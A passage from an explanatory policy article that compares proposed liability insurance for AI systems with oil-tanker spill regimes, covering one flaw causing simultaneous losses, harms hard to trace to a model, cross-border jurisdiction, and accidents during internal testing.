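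The issue will not be limited to weaker models. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's April 2026 prediction that open Chinese models would match his company's newest hacking abilities within a year and a half. If insurance made commercial models more expensive, some businesses would switch to downloadable ones that nobody insures. In Tsoy's model, businesses that rely on a free AI model generally get less total safety training, because no provider keeps improving it for them.

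### Simultaneous losses

Each tanker has its own liability limit, and a defect in one rarely causes another to spill on the same day. A flaw in an AI system can cause many accidents at once, so legislators would have to decide whether these count as one accident or several for the liability limit.

Suppose the same flaw led three retailers' agents to cause three hospital shutdowns, each costing $3 billion. If the $2 billion limit applied once, victims would collect 22% of their losses. If it applied to each shutdown, they would collect 67%, but the insurer would owe $6 billion. Insurers would want a single limit for all losses from one flaw, and victims would want a separate limit for each shutdown.

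### Harms that are hard to trace

Oil leaves visible evidence, and chemists can often match a slick to a particular ship, but the American spill fund has still often had to pay for "mystery spills". AI agents can leave less evidence than oil does.

A compensation fund could pay when nobody can tell whose model caused the harm. It would still need proof that the cause was an AI model and not an ordinary hacker, much as the tanker funds require proof that oil came from a ship. Without that requirement, AI companies would be paying for ordinary cybercrime.

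### No port at which to demand a certificate

AI services cross borders without passing through anything like a port. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local courts have jurisdiction over the company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

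Most businesses rent the computers on which they run powerful models, so cloud providers could do some of the insurance checks that ports do for ships. A government could also require insurance from any foreign developer that sells to its residents. Neither measure would reach someone running a downloaded model on private hardware, or a cloud provider in a country that ignored the requirement, as some ports ignore insurance rules for the shadow fleet.

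A port check would also come too late for accidents during internal tests, such as the Hugging Face breach. Shipping has no good equivalent to these accidents, because a tanker still in the yard carries no oil. An insurance requirement for frontier AI would therefore have to apply before a developer begins testing a model with dangerous abilities, and a regulator would need to know the model exists.
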